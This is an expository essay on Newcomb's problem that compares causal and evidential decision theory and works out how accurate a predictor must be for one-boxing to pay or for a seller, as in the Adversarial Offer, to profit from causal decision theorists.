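# How accurate a predictor must be to profit from causal decision theorists

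## Predictors, boxes and two ways of computing expected value

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she is unsure what each option will lead to. Under its two best-known rules, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. The rules differ over which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she judges an act by its causal effects, holding fixed her beliefs about whatever the act cannot affect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she judges an act by the outcome she should expect given that she performs it.

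The difference doesn't affect most choices. It matters when someone has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction, because the choice is then evidence about something it can't influence. A causal decision theorist ignores that evidence, so a sufficiently accurate predictor can leave her poorer. How accurate the predictor must be depends on the sums at stake and on what "poorer" means, and in some cases being right slightly more than half the time is enough.

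### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (which makes her a one-boxer) or take both (a two-boxer). A predictor with a good record has already predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

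| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. But a good predictor is usually right, so most people end up in the top left or bottom right cell, where only one-boxers get the million. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to solve the problem: 89 chose one box, 37 chose both, and 22 proposed cheating or rejected the set-up.

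The column-by-column argument depends on how the columns are labeled. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) relabels them "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 in the first column and $0 in the second, while two-boxing yields $1,000 and $1,001,000. Neither act is better in both columns, so the chooser needs a rule about which probabilities go with which act.

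### The two formulas

Write h₁ for the probability that the predictor foresaw one box, given that she takes one, and h₂ for the probability that he foresaw both, given that she takes both. EDT puts these conditional probabilities straight into the sum:

V(one box) = h₁ × 1,000,000 + (1 − h₁) × 0

V(both boxes) = (1 − h₂) × 1,001,000 + h₂ × 1,000

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets both probabilities at 0.9, which gives an expected value of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box.

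For CDT, write q for the probability that the opaque box is full, as the chooser judges it before she treats her own choice as evidence. The same q goes into both lines, since neither act can change what is in the box:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

The second line exceeds the first by exactly 1,000 whatever q is. A causal decision theorist doesn't even have to estimate q, and the predictor's accuracy appears nowhere in her sum. (Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, offer as a replacement for both rules, also leads to one-boxing.)

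Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts the contrast in terms statisticians will recognise. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who in fact do a, and CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if some outside intervention made everybody do a. If the act is smoking, EDT compares the average utility of actual smokers with that of actual non-smokers, while CDT compares the average if everyone smoked with the average if nobody did.

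A causal decision theorist need not be a fatalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. CDT condemns this reasoning because studying causes passing. A causal decision theorist sets aside the evidence an act gives about things it does not influence, and Nozick had an example meant to show that she is right to do so. A man knows that his father was one of two people, only one of whom carried a gene that kills in the middle thirties and also goes with a scholarly temperament. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player. Becoming an academic would be evidence that his father carried the gene, but it can't change who his father was, and Nozick thought it plainly wild to take up baseball for that reason. He also warned,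 fairly, that a clear case does not settle an unclear one, since whatever makes the first clear may be a reason to treat them differently.

Like most writing on the problem, these calculations treat dollars as utility, so an extra dollar is worth the same to the chooser however many she has. Neal calls this a convenience, because one can adjust the amounts for someone who values money differently until the ratios between the utilities are the same. Without that adjustment, any accuracy threshold would be different for someone who thinks a million dollars is only a hundred times as good as a thousand.

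The chooser also knows the rules, including how accurate the predictor is. Only the prediction is secret. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, set the same condition for the buyers in their examples, so deception can't explain why a buyer loses money.

The prediction comes before the choice, with no tampering afterwards. Otherwise the two theories would agree. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, a causal decision theorist who meets the predictor *before* he has examined her would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, because the commitment would then help cause the million to be there. Some of Gardner's correspondents suggested instead deciding on one box while the predictor was watching and hoping for a last-minute change of heart. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor.

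### What an accurate predictor gets right

"He is right 90% of the time" can describe several quite different predictors. Imagine 100 people who have played the game, of whom 20 took one box and 80 took both:

| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Took both boxes | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The *hit rate* for a choice is the share of people making that choice whom the predictor got right. In the table, it is 12 in 20, or 60%, for one-boxers and 76 in 80, or 95%, for two-boxers. These are the h₁ and h₂ of the EDT formula. *Overall accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are correct, whatever people chose, which here is 88 in 100. The *edge* is the sum of the two hit rates minus one, or 0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55. It equals the difference between the share of one-boxers whose opaque box was full (60%)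 and the share of two-boxers whose opaque box was full (5%). The edge is zero when the prediction is unrelated to the choice.

People usually quote overall accuracy, but it can be badly misleading, because one-boxers can do better than two-boxers with a less accurate predictor and worse with a more accurate one. Suppose a predictor writes down "both boxes" for each of the same 100 people. His overall accuracy is 80%, but his hit rates are 0% for one-boxers and 100% for two-boxers, so his edge is zero. He never fills a box, so one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000 each. A predictor who gets 60% of each group right has an overall accuracy of only 60%, but his edge is 0.20, and one-boxers average $600,000 against $401,000 for two-boxers.

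This problem does not arise if the two hit rates are equal. Overall accuracy then equals that shared rate, however many people choose each option, and the edge is twice the rate minus one. Neal mostly assumes equal hit rates for simplicity.

Schmidtz and Wright report another ambiguity, which the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975. "Right 90% of the time" could naturally be read as the share of one-box predictions that come true. In the table, 12 of the 16 one-box predictions come true, or 75%, but the predictor is right about only 60% of the one-boxers, and the EDT formula requires this second figure.

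A hit rate describes a population, but an evidential decision theorist needs a probability for her own case. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the chooser knows about herself should change her estimate of the probability that the predictor is right, given her choice. He shows how easily this condition fails with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Her choice is then no further evidence about what the box contains, and EDT gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, even though the oracle is still right about 99% of contestants. Neal adds that people can more easily think themselves exceptions to a 90% predictor than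 to a 99.99% one, which is a reason to be careful when applying a modest accuracy for a population to one person.

### Whose break-even point

A break-even accuracy is the accuracy at which some gain or loss is zero. It depends on whose gain or loss we mean, and with predictors there are three candidates that are easy to confuse.

With the usual sums and a predictor that is equally accurate for both groups, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The EDT formula uses the same arithmetic, so an evidential decision theorist who thinks she is typical switches to one-boxing at the same accuracy. A causal decision theorist can accept all these figures and still deny that group averages should guide an individual's choice. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, objected that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of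 two groups of people when they should compare the alternatives open to one individual.

Or one can ask when a seller profits from a buyer. Suppose she sells sealed boxes, some of which hold a prize. Her average profit on a sale is

price − P(prize in the box, given that he buys it) × prize

Oesterheld and Conitzer use this sum for their Adversarial Offer, in which a seller offers two boxes and puts money in each one she predicts the buyer will not buy. The probability has to be conditional on the purchase because the seller pays out only on boxes that people buy.

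When a CDT buyer accepts the offer is a separate matter again. He values the purchase at

P(prize in the box) × prize − price

where the probability is the one he holds before counting his own decision as evidence. Nothing guarantees that the predictor's accuracy enters into it. In Newcomb's problem it never does, and so there is no accuracy at which a causal decision theorist switches to one box.

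The *payoff ratio* is the price divided by the prize. The seller profits when the probability of a prize given a purchase is below this ratio, and the CDT buyer buys when his unconditional probability of a prize is above it. If a box costs $40 and the prize is $100, the ratio is 0.4. Suppose the buyer thinks a box has a 50% chance of containing the prize, but only 30% of the boxes people buy contain one. He calculates an expected gain of $10, while the seller makes an average of $10 per sale. An evidential decision theorist would use the 30% and decline to buy.

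(With a single box this buyer might not stay interested. The surer he becomes that he will buy, the closer his 50% must sink towards 30%. Oesterheld and Conitzer's second box takes care of that, since at least one of the two always looks worth buying to him.)

### Missed gains and voluntary losses

A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty still leaves $1,000 richer. This is a *missed gain*, meaning that she gets less than another chooser would have but loses nothing. The most common objection to CDT is that one-boxers do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common reply is that Newcomb's problem is an odd case in which irrational people get the prizes. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reply. They point out that the predictor pays for the act he foresees, regardless of how the chooser decided on it, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box.

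Oesterheld and Conitzer, who are critics of CDT, concede that no decision theory can be expected to always earn its followers the most money, because for any theory one can describe a benefactor who rewards people simply for following a different one. That seems right, and it means that a missed gain is weak evidence against a theory until someone has shown that the benefactor isn't rewarding people simply for the theory they follow.

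A *voluntary loss* occurs when someone ends up with less than she started with, on average or for certain, although she could have declined at no cost. The benefactor trick doesn't provide a general method for causing voluntary losses, because someone who fails to qualify for a reward can still keep what she started with. Charging admission to Newcomb's problem doesn't provide one either, because a causal decision theorist can foresee that her opaque box will be empty and won't pay more than the $1,000 she expects to get.

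The two also differ in who would want to arrange them. The host of the 100 players in the table fills 16 opaque boxes, gives 80 people the transparent one as well, and so pays out $16,080,000 and gets nothing in return. Neal believes that one could build a working Newcomb predictor today from ordinary statistical patterns, but even he thinks it unlikely that anyone will, partly because of the expense. A causal decision theorist can therefore reply that even if two-boxing is a mistake, nobody is going to offer her the game, so she loses practically nothing by keeping her theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that she can't say this about a voluntary loss to another person, because anyone who can predict her well enough would profit from her loss and so has a reason to seek her out and make the offer.

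The incentive affects how often such offers would turn up, and so whether a causal decision theorist can ignore them, but it doesn't show that accepting one is irrational. When the loss is only an average, it appears in the seller's accounts over many sales, while each CDT buyer calculates when he pays that he stands to gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two theories dispute the meaning of "expectation", and for that reason they consider a guaranteed loss the more convincing case.

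## The accuracy at which one-boxing pays more in Newcomb's problem

Call the small sum in the transparent box S and the large sum in the opaque box L. As before, h₁ and h₂ are the predictor's hit rates for one-boxers and two-boxers. A share h₁ of one-boxers find the opaque box full, and so does the share 1 − h₂ of two-boxers about whom the predictor was wrong. The average takings are therefore

one-boxers: h₁ × L

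two-boxers: S + (1 − h₂) × L

One-boxers average more when the first line is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in L gives (h₁ + h₂ − 1) × L > S, and dividing by L gives

h₁ + h₂ − 1 > S/L

The left side is the edge and the right side is the payoff ratio, so one-boxers do better on average exactly when the edge exceeds the payoff ratio. If the predictor has the same accuracy p for both groups, the edge is 2p − 1 and the condition becomes

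p > 1/2 + S/(2L)

With $1,000 in the transparent box and a possible $1,000,000 in the opaque one, the threshold is 0.5005. It is so low because a few extra full boxes make up for the $1,000 that each one-boxer gives up. Suppose 10,000 one-boxers and 10,000 two-boxers face a predictor who tosses a coin. In each group 5,000 people find the million, but the two-boxers also get $1,000 each, which puts them $10 million ahead in total. The one-boxers would draw level if they found ten more full boxes than the two-boxers did. This happens if the predictor classifies 5,005 people in each group correctly instead of 5,000.

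When the two sums are closer together, he has to be much better:

| L divided by S | Opaque box, if S is $1,000 | Edge needed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 100 | $100,000 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | $2,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | $1,000 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, one-boxers only match two-boxers even with a perfect predictor, since everyone leaves with $1,000. If L is smaller than S, one-boxers average less whatever the predictor does. Neal notes that writers sometimes cut the ratio of L to S to 100 or 10, perhaps because it is easier to believe that someone values money in proportion to its amount when the sums are closer.

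By the same condition, one-boxing pays more when the large sum exceeds S divided by the predictor's edge. A predictor who is right 51% of the time has an edge of 0.02, so with $1,000 in the transparent box, the large sum must exceed $50,000. Sjölander proves that for any predictor better than blind guessing, EDT recommends one-boxing if the large sum is big enough.

With the usual sums, the averages at several accuracies are:

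| Accuracy | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average | One-boxers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

Each percentage point of accuracy adds $10,000 to the average payoff from one-boxing and subtracts $10,000 from the average payoff from two-boxing. *Newcomb's paradox*, a worked exercise in probability, calculates the same averages and concludes that a player should take only the opaque box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. Causal decision theorists accept the averages but reject that conclusion.

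### Uncertainty about the accuracy

Distinguishing a 51% predictor from one who is guessing would require a long record. Even after 11,000 predictions, the predictor's expected score would be only about two standard errors above the 50.05% threshold. A chooser facing a weak predictor will therefore usually consider a range of possible accuracies.

For EDT, only the mean of that range matters. Both average payoffs are linear in p, so averaging them over the possible accuracies gives the same result as calculating them at the average accuracy. Suppose she thinks the predictor is equally likely to be right 50% or 60% of the time. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 or $600,000, which averages $550,000, and two-boxing is worth $501,000 or $401,000, which averages $451,000. A predictor known to be right 55% of the time would give the same two averages.

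Someone who is 99% sure that the predictor is a fraud tossing coins, and thinks there is a 1% chance he is infallible, should expect him to be right with probability 0.505. Her expected values are $505,000 for one box and $496,000 for two, so EDT still recommends taking one box. The break-even credence in his infallibility is one in a thousand.

The shortcut works only if her choice gives her no evidence about the predictor's accuracy. If it does give her evidence, she needs the mean hit rate for one-boxers given that she one-boxes, and the mean hit rate for two-boxers given that she two-boxes. The shortcut works regardless of how she values money, because the accuracy enters her calculation only as a probability.

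### When extra money is worth less

Let w be what the chooser already owns and u(x) the utility to her of owning x dollars in all. With equal hit rates, EDT favors one box when

p × u(w + L) + (1 − p) × u(w) > p × u(w + S) + (1 − p) × u(w + L + S)

Solving for p gives a threshold of (1 + r)/2, where r is the average utility the $1,000 adds divided by the average utility the million adds. The first average covers the cases where the opaque box is empty and where it is full, and the second covers the cases with and without the $1,000.

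Take logarithmic utility, under which doubling one's wealth is worth the same to rich and poor. For a chooser who owns $10,000, the small sum adds 0.0953 units of utility if the opaque box is empty and only 0.0010 if it is full. The million adds 4.615 units without the $1,000 and 4.521 with it. The ratio r is then 0.0105, which makes the million worth about 95 times as much as the thousand, and the threshold is about 0.505. It depends on how much she starts with:

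| Wealth before playing | Accuracy needed, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.575 |
| $1,000 | 0.526 |
| $10,000 | 0.505 |
| $100,000 | 0.5011 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.5005 |

Poorer choosers need a more accurate predictor for one-boxing to be worthwhile, because two-boxing guarantees that they won't leave with nothing. Someone who needs exactly $1,000 for an operation and has no use for anything more should take both boxes unless the predictor is perfect. But the diminishing value of money doesn't always raise the threshold. If each extra dollar were worth less than the one before by a fixed amount, the increase in the value of the $1,000 when the other box is empty would equal the decrease when it is full, and the threshold would stay at 0.5005. The threshold is always above one half for anyone who always prefers more money to less.

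William Riker, a political scientist, suggested in a letter that people might disagree about the problem because they value money differently. Nozick, discussing the letter in Gardner's column, answered that such different utilities would also lead to different choices among ordinary gambles, and one-boxers and two-boxers need not differ in those. The arithmetic supports Nozick. With logarithmic utility, even someone who owns a single dollar has a threshold of only 0.667. A person would need an r above 0.8 to take both boxes against a 90% predictor because of how she values money. If extra money is worth less and less to her, she would then also choose a certain $1,000 over an 80% chance of a million dollars, and few two-boxers would do that.

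### How opinion on the required accuracy changed

At an accuracy of 0.6, one-boxers average $199,000 more than two-boxers. Nozick nevertheless presumed, in a passage of his 1969 paper that Neal quotes, that at this accuracy "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". He also called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right.

Perhaps 0.6 seems unimpressive because most individual comparisons still favor two-boxers. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one-boxer is richer only if the predictor was right about both of them, which at 0.6 happens 36% of the time. In the other 64% of pairs the two-boxer is richer, usually by just $1,000. One-boxers win most pairings only when p² exceeds one half, which requires an accuracy above about 0.707. Nothing in the passage indicates that Nozick had this in mind, and expected value depends on the size of each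 difference as well as its direction.

By 1974 Nozick had read several hundred pages of letters about Newcomb's problem. Many of the readers who recommended one box had calculated the expected values and said they would take only the opaque box if the predictor's accuracy was at least 0.5005. Nozick remarked in Gardner's column that these readers saw no problem, and that their cutoff assumed utility proportional to money.

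In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) observed that the predictor need not be extremely reliable, though people usually describe it that way. He averaged the chooser's confidence that the prediction is right given that she takes the thousand and her confidence that it is right given that she doesn't. Averaging lets the formula cover unequal hit rates. He showed that the two conceptions of rationality disagree exactly when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. He put the threshold at 0.5005 if value is proportional to money and perhaps somewhat higher otherwise, so a predictive process that does "little better than chance" can be enough to produce the disagreement.

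Lewis wanted a low standard because he was arguing that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which another person's choice serves as the prediction, and other people are poor predictors of what one will do. He also said that if a process misses the standard, either because people choose at random or because the thousand is worth too much relative to the million, taking the thousand is rational on any conception of rationality, so the two theories agree.

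Neal, writing in 2026, accepts the 0.5005 threshold but thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave at 0.6, where he expects that many would take one box. He has no count of choices at that accuracy, so his view, like Nozick's, is a guess. His point about philosophers' arguments is better supported. Several philosophers describe the predictor as 90% reliable. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend one-boxing because it has the better average return, suppose a reliability of 95%. Neal points out that their argument seems to apply equally well at 51%. Someone who finds it convincing at 95% but not at 51% must have some further reason for one-boxing, such as a feeling that a very reliable prediction is almost a consequence of the choice.

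### The causal reply

Lewis and Neal would both still take two boxes above the threshold. Lewis considered this rational "no matter how reliable" the prediction might be. The reason is the dominance argument that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque one holds. Raising the predictor's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.999 changes how many one-boxers and two-boxers have full boxes, but taking both still brings $1,000 more for any particular box, so CDT has no threshold.

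Neal retells an old illustration in which a friend stands behind the boxes and can see into the open back of the opaque one, but isn't allowed to speak. Whatever she sees, she would want the chooser to take both boxes. The chooser knows this without being told, and a more accurate predictor would not change what the friend wants.

In Gardner's column, Nozick corrected the many letter-writers who thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. He explained that a person who follows the dominance argument expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. She expects the opaque box to be empty, and leaving the $1,000 behind would not fill it. Her reasoning also doesn't depend on when the prediction is made. Lewis pointed out that the prediction could come during or after the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it.

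An evidential decision theorist will answer that one-boxers are richer on average, an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?" Neal has a variant of the problem in which one-boxers are no richer than two-boxers within the same population. A predictor makes the same prediction for everybody in the population. He fills all the opaque boxes if most people there would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take two. The participants learn only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Someone who considers herself typical, and has no idea which figure is right, should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. The probability that her opaque box is full is 0.8 given that she takes one box and 0.2 given that she takes both, so EDT's expected values are $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for two.

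Now imagine two such towns with 100 participants each:

| | One-boxers | Their average | Two-boxers | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town where most take one box | 80 | $1,000,000 | 20 | $1,001,000 |
| Town where most take both | 20 | $0 | 80 | $1,000 |
| Both towns together | 100 | $800,000 | 100 | $201,000 |

In each town, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. If we pool the towns, one-boxers get $599,000 more on average, because most of them live where the boxes are full. The pooled averages are EDT's expected values, while the comparison within each town is the causal one. The two comparisons differ because a participant doesn't know which town she lives in, and taking one box won't move her to the other town.

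Neal thinks the standard problem is similar when the predictor works from statistics about groups of people. Many influences, most of them unknown to the chooser, affect both her choice and the past choices on which the predictor relies. Neal argues that if she knew exactly how these influences worked, she would clearly have reason to take both boxes. Since this is true however they work, she should take both even without knowing. In a passage Neal quotes, Ahmed rejects this kind of inference because her act is evidence about the box only until she learns how the influences work. She therefore faces different problems before and after learning this, and it may be rational to act differently in them.

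That disagreement is central, and the predictor's accuracy has no bearing on it. The two towns show that group averages can differ widely even though nobody in either town would have gained by taking one box. An evidential decision theorist can agree with that and still say that someone who doesn't know which town is hers should go by the pooled figures.

Neal makes one exception to two-boxing. He believes that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that a conscious simulation could not tell whether it was the real person. If the chooser may be the simulation, her choice may cause the million to be in the box, so CDT can recommend one-boxing. If she cares about the real person's money as her own, she should take one box once she gives more than about one chance in a thousand to being the simulation. The recommendation changes because of her choice's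 causal effect, and high accuracy matters only as evidence of a simulation.

### What two-boxers can lose, and what an entry fee would change

Two-boxers always get at least $1,000, so only one-boxers can leave Newcomb's problem with nothing. Against a predictor that is 90% accurate, one in ten one-boxers does. A more accurate predictor lowers two-boxers' average payoff towards $1,000.

Gallow's review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* retells the problem so that only the one-boxer can lose money. An evil genius gives someone an opaque envelope containing a check, which he may keep, and he must decide whether to pay her £1,000. Years ago she scanned his brain, and if she predicted that he would pay, she made the check out for £1,000,000. Paying corresponds to taking one box, and he ends up £1,000 poorer if he pays after she wrongly predicted that he would refuse. The break-even accuracy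 is still 0.5005, because every payoff is £1,000 lower than in the original problem.

An entry fee would seem to be the obvious way to make two-boxers lose. Suppose everyone pays $150,000 to play against a 90% predictor. Two-boxers then lose $49,000 on average and one-boxers gain $750,000. The fee doesn't affect the choice between the boxes, since it comes off both averages equally, and by the time anyone chooses, she has already paid it. (With logarithmic utility it does affect EDT's threshold, because the player is poorer when she chooses. A $9,000 fee raises the threshold from 0.505 to 0.526 for someone who began with $10,000.)

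But a causal decision theorist, who can foresee that she will take both boxes, will not pay $150,000 to play. She has a 10% chance of finding the million, so she will pay at most $101,000. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $900,000. At fees between these two figures, the causal decision theorist declines to play, while the evidential decision theorist plays and expects a profit. The causal decision theorist misses a gain, as she did when playing was free, but loses no money.

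The organizer can't profit from either of them on average, because a two-boxer costs him $101,000 and a one-boxer costs him $900,000, and neither will pay more than that to play. To profit, he needs a customer who misjudges what she will do. A two-boxer who thinks the opaque box has an even chance of being full, and overlooks what her own choice implies about it, would value the game at $501,000. If she paid $300,000 to play, she would lose $199,000 on average. She would lose because she failed to foresee her own choice, but a causal decision theorist can easily foresee that choice in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing is better whatever the box contains.

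A fee for taking the transparent box works differently, because it changes what the choice causes. If the fee is $400, the transparent box is worth only $600, and EDT's threshold drops to 0.5003. If the fee is more than $1,000, a causal decision theorist also takes one box, even if the predictor is only guessing.

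## The accuracy a box seller needs to profit from a causal buyer

A causal decision theorist won't overpay to play Newcomb's problem, because she can foresee her own choice. A predictor who wants her money must make an offer that looks worth taking whatever she believes about the prediction. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe such a game. The chooser pays nothing to play, so she can't lose money, but she can in a very similar game.

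She may take only one of box A, box B and an envelope that holds $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater divided $100 between the boxes yesterday, after predicting her choice.

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| She takes B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| She takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The two boxes contain $100 in total in every column, so their expected values also add up to $100, whatever probabilities she gives the three predictions. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to her, and under CDT she should take a box. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope instead.

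A box-taker's average winnings depend partly on what the Frustrater predicts when he is wrong. Let a be the probability that he predicted the right box, given that she takes one. If his mistakes are always predictions of the other box, she averages (1 − a) × $100, which is less than $40 once a exceeds 0.6. If he always wrongly predicts the envelope, she averages (1 − a) × $50, which is less than $40 once a exceeds 0.2. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, considers a predictor who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are split evenly between the other box and the envelope. Box-takers then average $7.50, and the break-even accuracy for an even split is about 0.47. Whatever the mix of mistakes, box-takers average less than $40 if a exceeds 0.6.

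Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, double the money in the boxes to $200 and judge that this doesn't weaken the case for the envelope. That is true for the perfectly reliable predictors in their calculations, since a box-taker then gets nothing in either game, but not for some less accurate predictors. Against a predictor who is right 70% of the time and otherwise predicts the other box, box-takers average $30 in the original game and $60 in the doubled one, so even an evidential decision theorist would take a box in the doubled game. Doubling the money raises the accuracy that is always enough from 0.6 to 0.8.

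Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, so their verdict is more awkward for CDT than the same verdict from a one-boxer. They hold that one-boxers end up richer because they nearly always choose in a room with a million dollars in it, while two-boxers nearly always choose in a room with a thousand. That explanation doesn't carry over to the Frustrater, whose room holds $140 whatever he predicted.

They make this point with a variant in which one of two boxes, white or black, holds $100 and the other is empty. The chooser presses a button for one of the boxes with either hand, and gets an extra $5 for using her right. The predictor has put the $100 in the box he thinks she won't choose, but he is right about 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones. People who use their right hand average $15 and those who use their left average $50, though the same $105 is available to everyone.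 CDT recommends the right hand, because using it causes her to gain $5 whichever button she presses. People who use their left hand still average more as long as the predictor is right about more than 55% of right-handed presses.

Someone who opens an empty box in any of these games misses a gain but loses nothing. If the $40 were her own money and she had to pay it to get a box, she would lose money on average against a predictor who is right more than 60% of the time.

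### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer turns the game into a sale of this kind. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy neither, both do. Both parties believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral and cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

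| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| He buys B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| He buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When he buys a box, she has foreseen it three times in four, and the box is empty. One time in four it holds $3. Her average profit on a sale is

1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25

and his average loss is the same. An evidential decision theorist declines, and so do followers of the other theories that recommend one-boxing.

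A causal decision theorist must buy, whatever he believes about the prediction. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and neither. They add up to 1. Since B1 holds money unless she predicted B1, the probability that it holds money is 1 − p₁, and for B2 it is 1 − p₂. Adding the two gives

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) = 2 − (p₁ + p₂) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to 1 or more can't both be below one half, so he gives at least one of the boxes a probability of 1/2 or more of holding $3. By his reckoning that box is worth at least $1.50 and costs $1. Declining is worth nothing, and so CDT tells him to buy.

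If the buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller predicted B1, a 30% chance that she predicted B2 and a 10% chance that she predicted neither, he gives B1 a 40% chance of holding money and B2 a 70% chance. He therefore values B2 at $2.10 and expects to gain $1.10 by buying it. The seller, knowing only that he has bought B2, expects to pay out on it one time in four.

The buyer can accept the 75% figure and still give each box an even chance of holding money. Suppose he is sure he will buy a box, has no idea which one, and assumes that the seller errs only by predicting the wrong box. B1 holds money 25% of the time if he buys it and 75% of the time if he buys B2, so the probability before he decides is 50%. CDT uses the 50% figure because his decision can't change where the money is.

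A seller's profit depends on how accurately she predicts the choices of people who buy, so she can have high overall accuracy and still lose money. Suppose 100 people hear the offer and 90 decline, all as she predicted. If she predicted the right box for only five of the ten buyers, her overall accuracy is 95%, but she takes in $10 and pays out $15, a loss of $5. A wrong prediction about a buyer loses her the same amount whether she expected him to choose the other box or to decline, because the box he bought holds $3 either way.

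The room argument doesn't work as a defense of CDT here either. The seller puts $3 in the boxes for a person she expects to buy and $6 for one she expects to decline, so those who decline do have more money in front of them. But they take none of it, and they end up better off than the buyers only because they keep their dollar.

### Prices, prizes and accuracies

Now let the price be c and the prize v, and let a be the seller's accuracy about people who buy. The proof guarantees a sale if half the prize is more than the price, and her average profit is the price minus what she pays out for her mistakes:

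the buyer always buys if v > 2c

the seller profits if c − (1 − a)v > 0, which means a > 1 − c/v

With a price of $1 and a prize of $3, the second condition requires an accuracy of only 2/3, so the seller in the original example is more accurate than she needs to be. A bigger prize would raise the accuracy she needs, and a smaller one would lower it, because she pays the prize whenever she is wrong. Prize size has the opposite effect in Newcomb's problem, where a bigger prize lowers the accuracy needed for one-boxers to do better than two-boxers.

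Suppose her accuracy is 1/2 + e, where e may be as small as one likes. She is then wrong with probability 1/2 − e, and both conditions hold if

2c < v < 2c/(1 − 2e)

The lower limit is always below the upper one when e is above zero. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this range for a price of $1, and conclude that a CDT buyer is safe only if completely unpredictable. A seller who filled one of the boxes at random would be right half the time, so she only needs to do slightly better than chance.

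She earns most when the prize is barely more than twice the price. As v approaches 2c, her profit approaches c − (1/2 − e) × 2c = 2ec, or 2e for each dollar of the price. If her hit rate is the same for both boxes, 2e is also her edge. She can keep nearly all of the price if she is nearly always right, and a tenth of it if she is right 55% of the time.

For a price of $1:

| Accuracy | Largest prize before she loses | Average profit, $3 prize | Average profit, $2.10 prize | Limit of her profit |
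|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2.04 | −$0.47 | −$0.029 | $0.02 |
| 0.55 | $2.22 | −$0.35 | $0.055 | $0.10 |
| 0.6 | $2.50 | −$0.20 | $0.16 | $0.20 |
| 0.75 | $4.00 | $0.25 | $0.475 | $0.50 |
| 0.9 | $10.00 | $0.70 | $0.79 | $0.80 |

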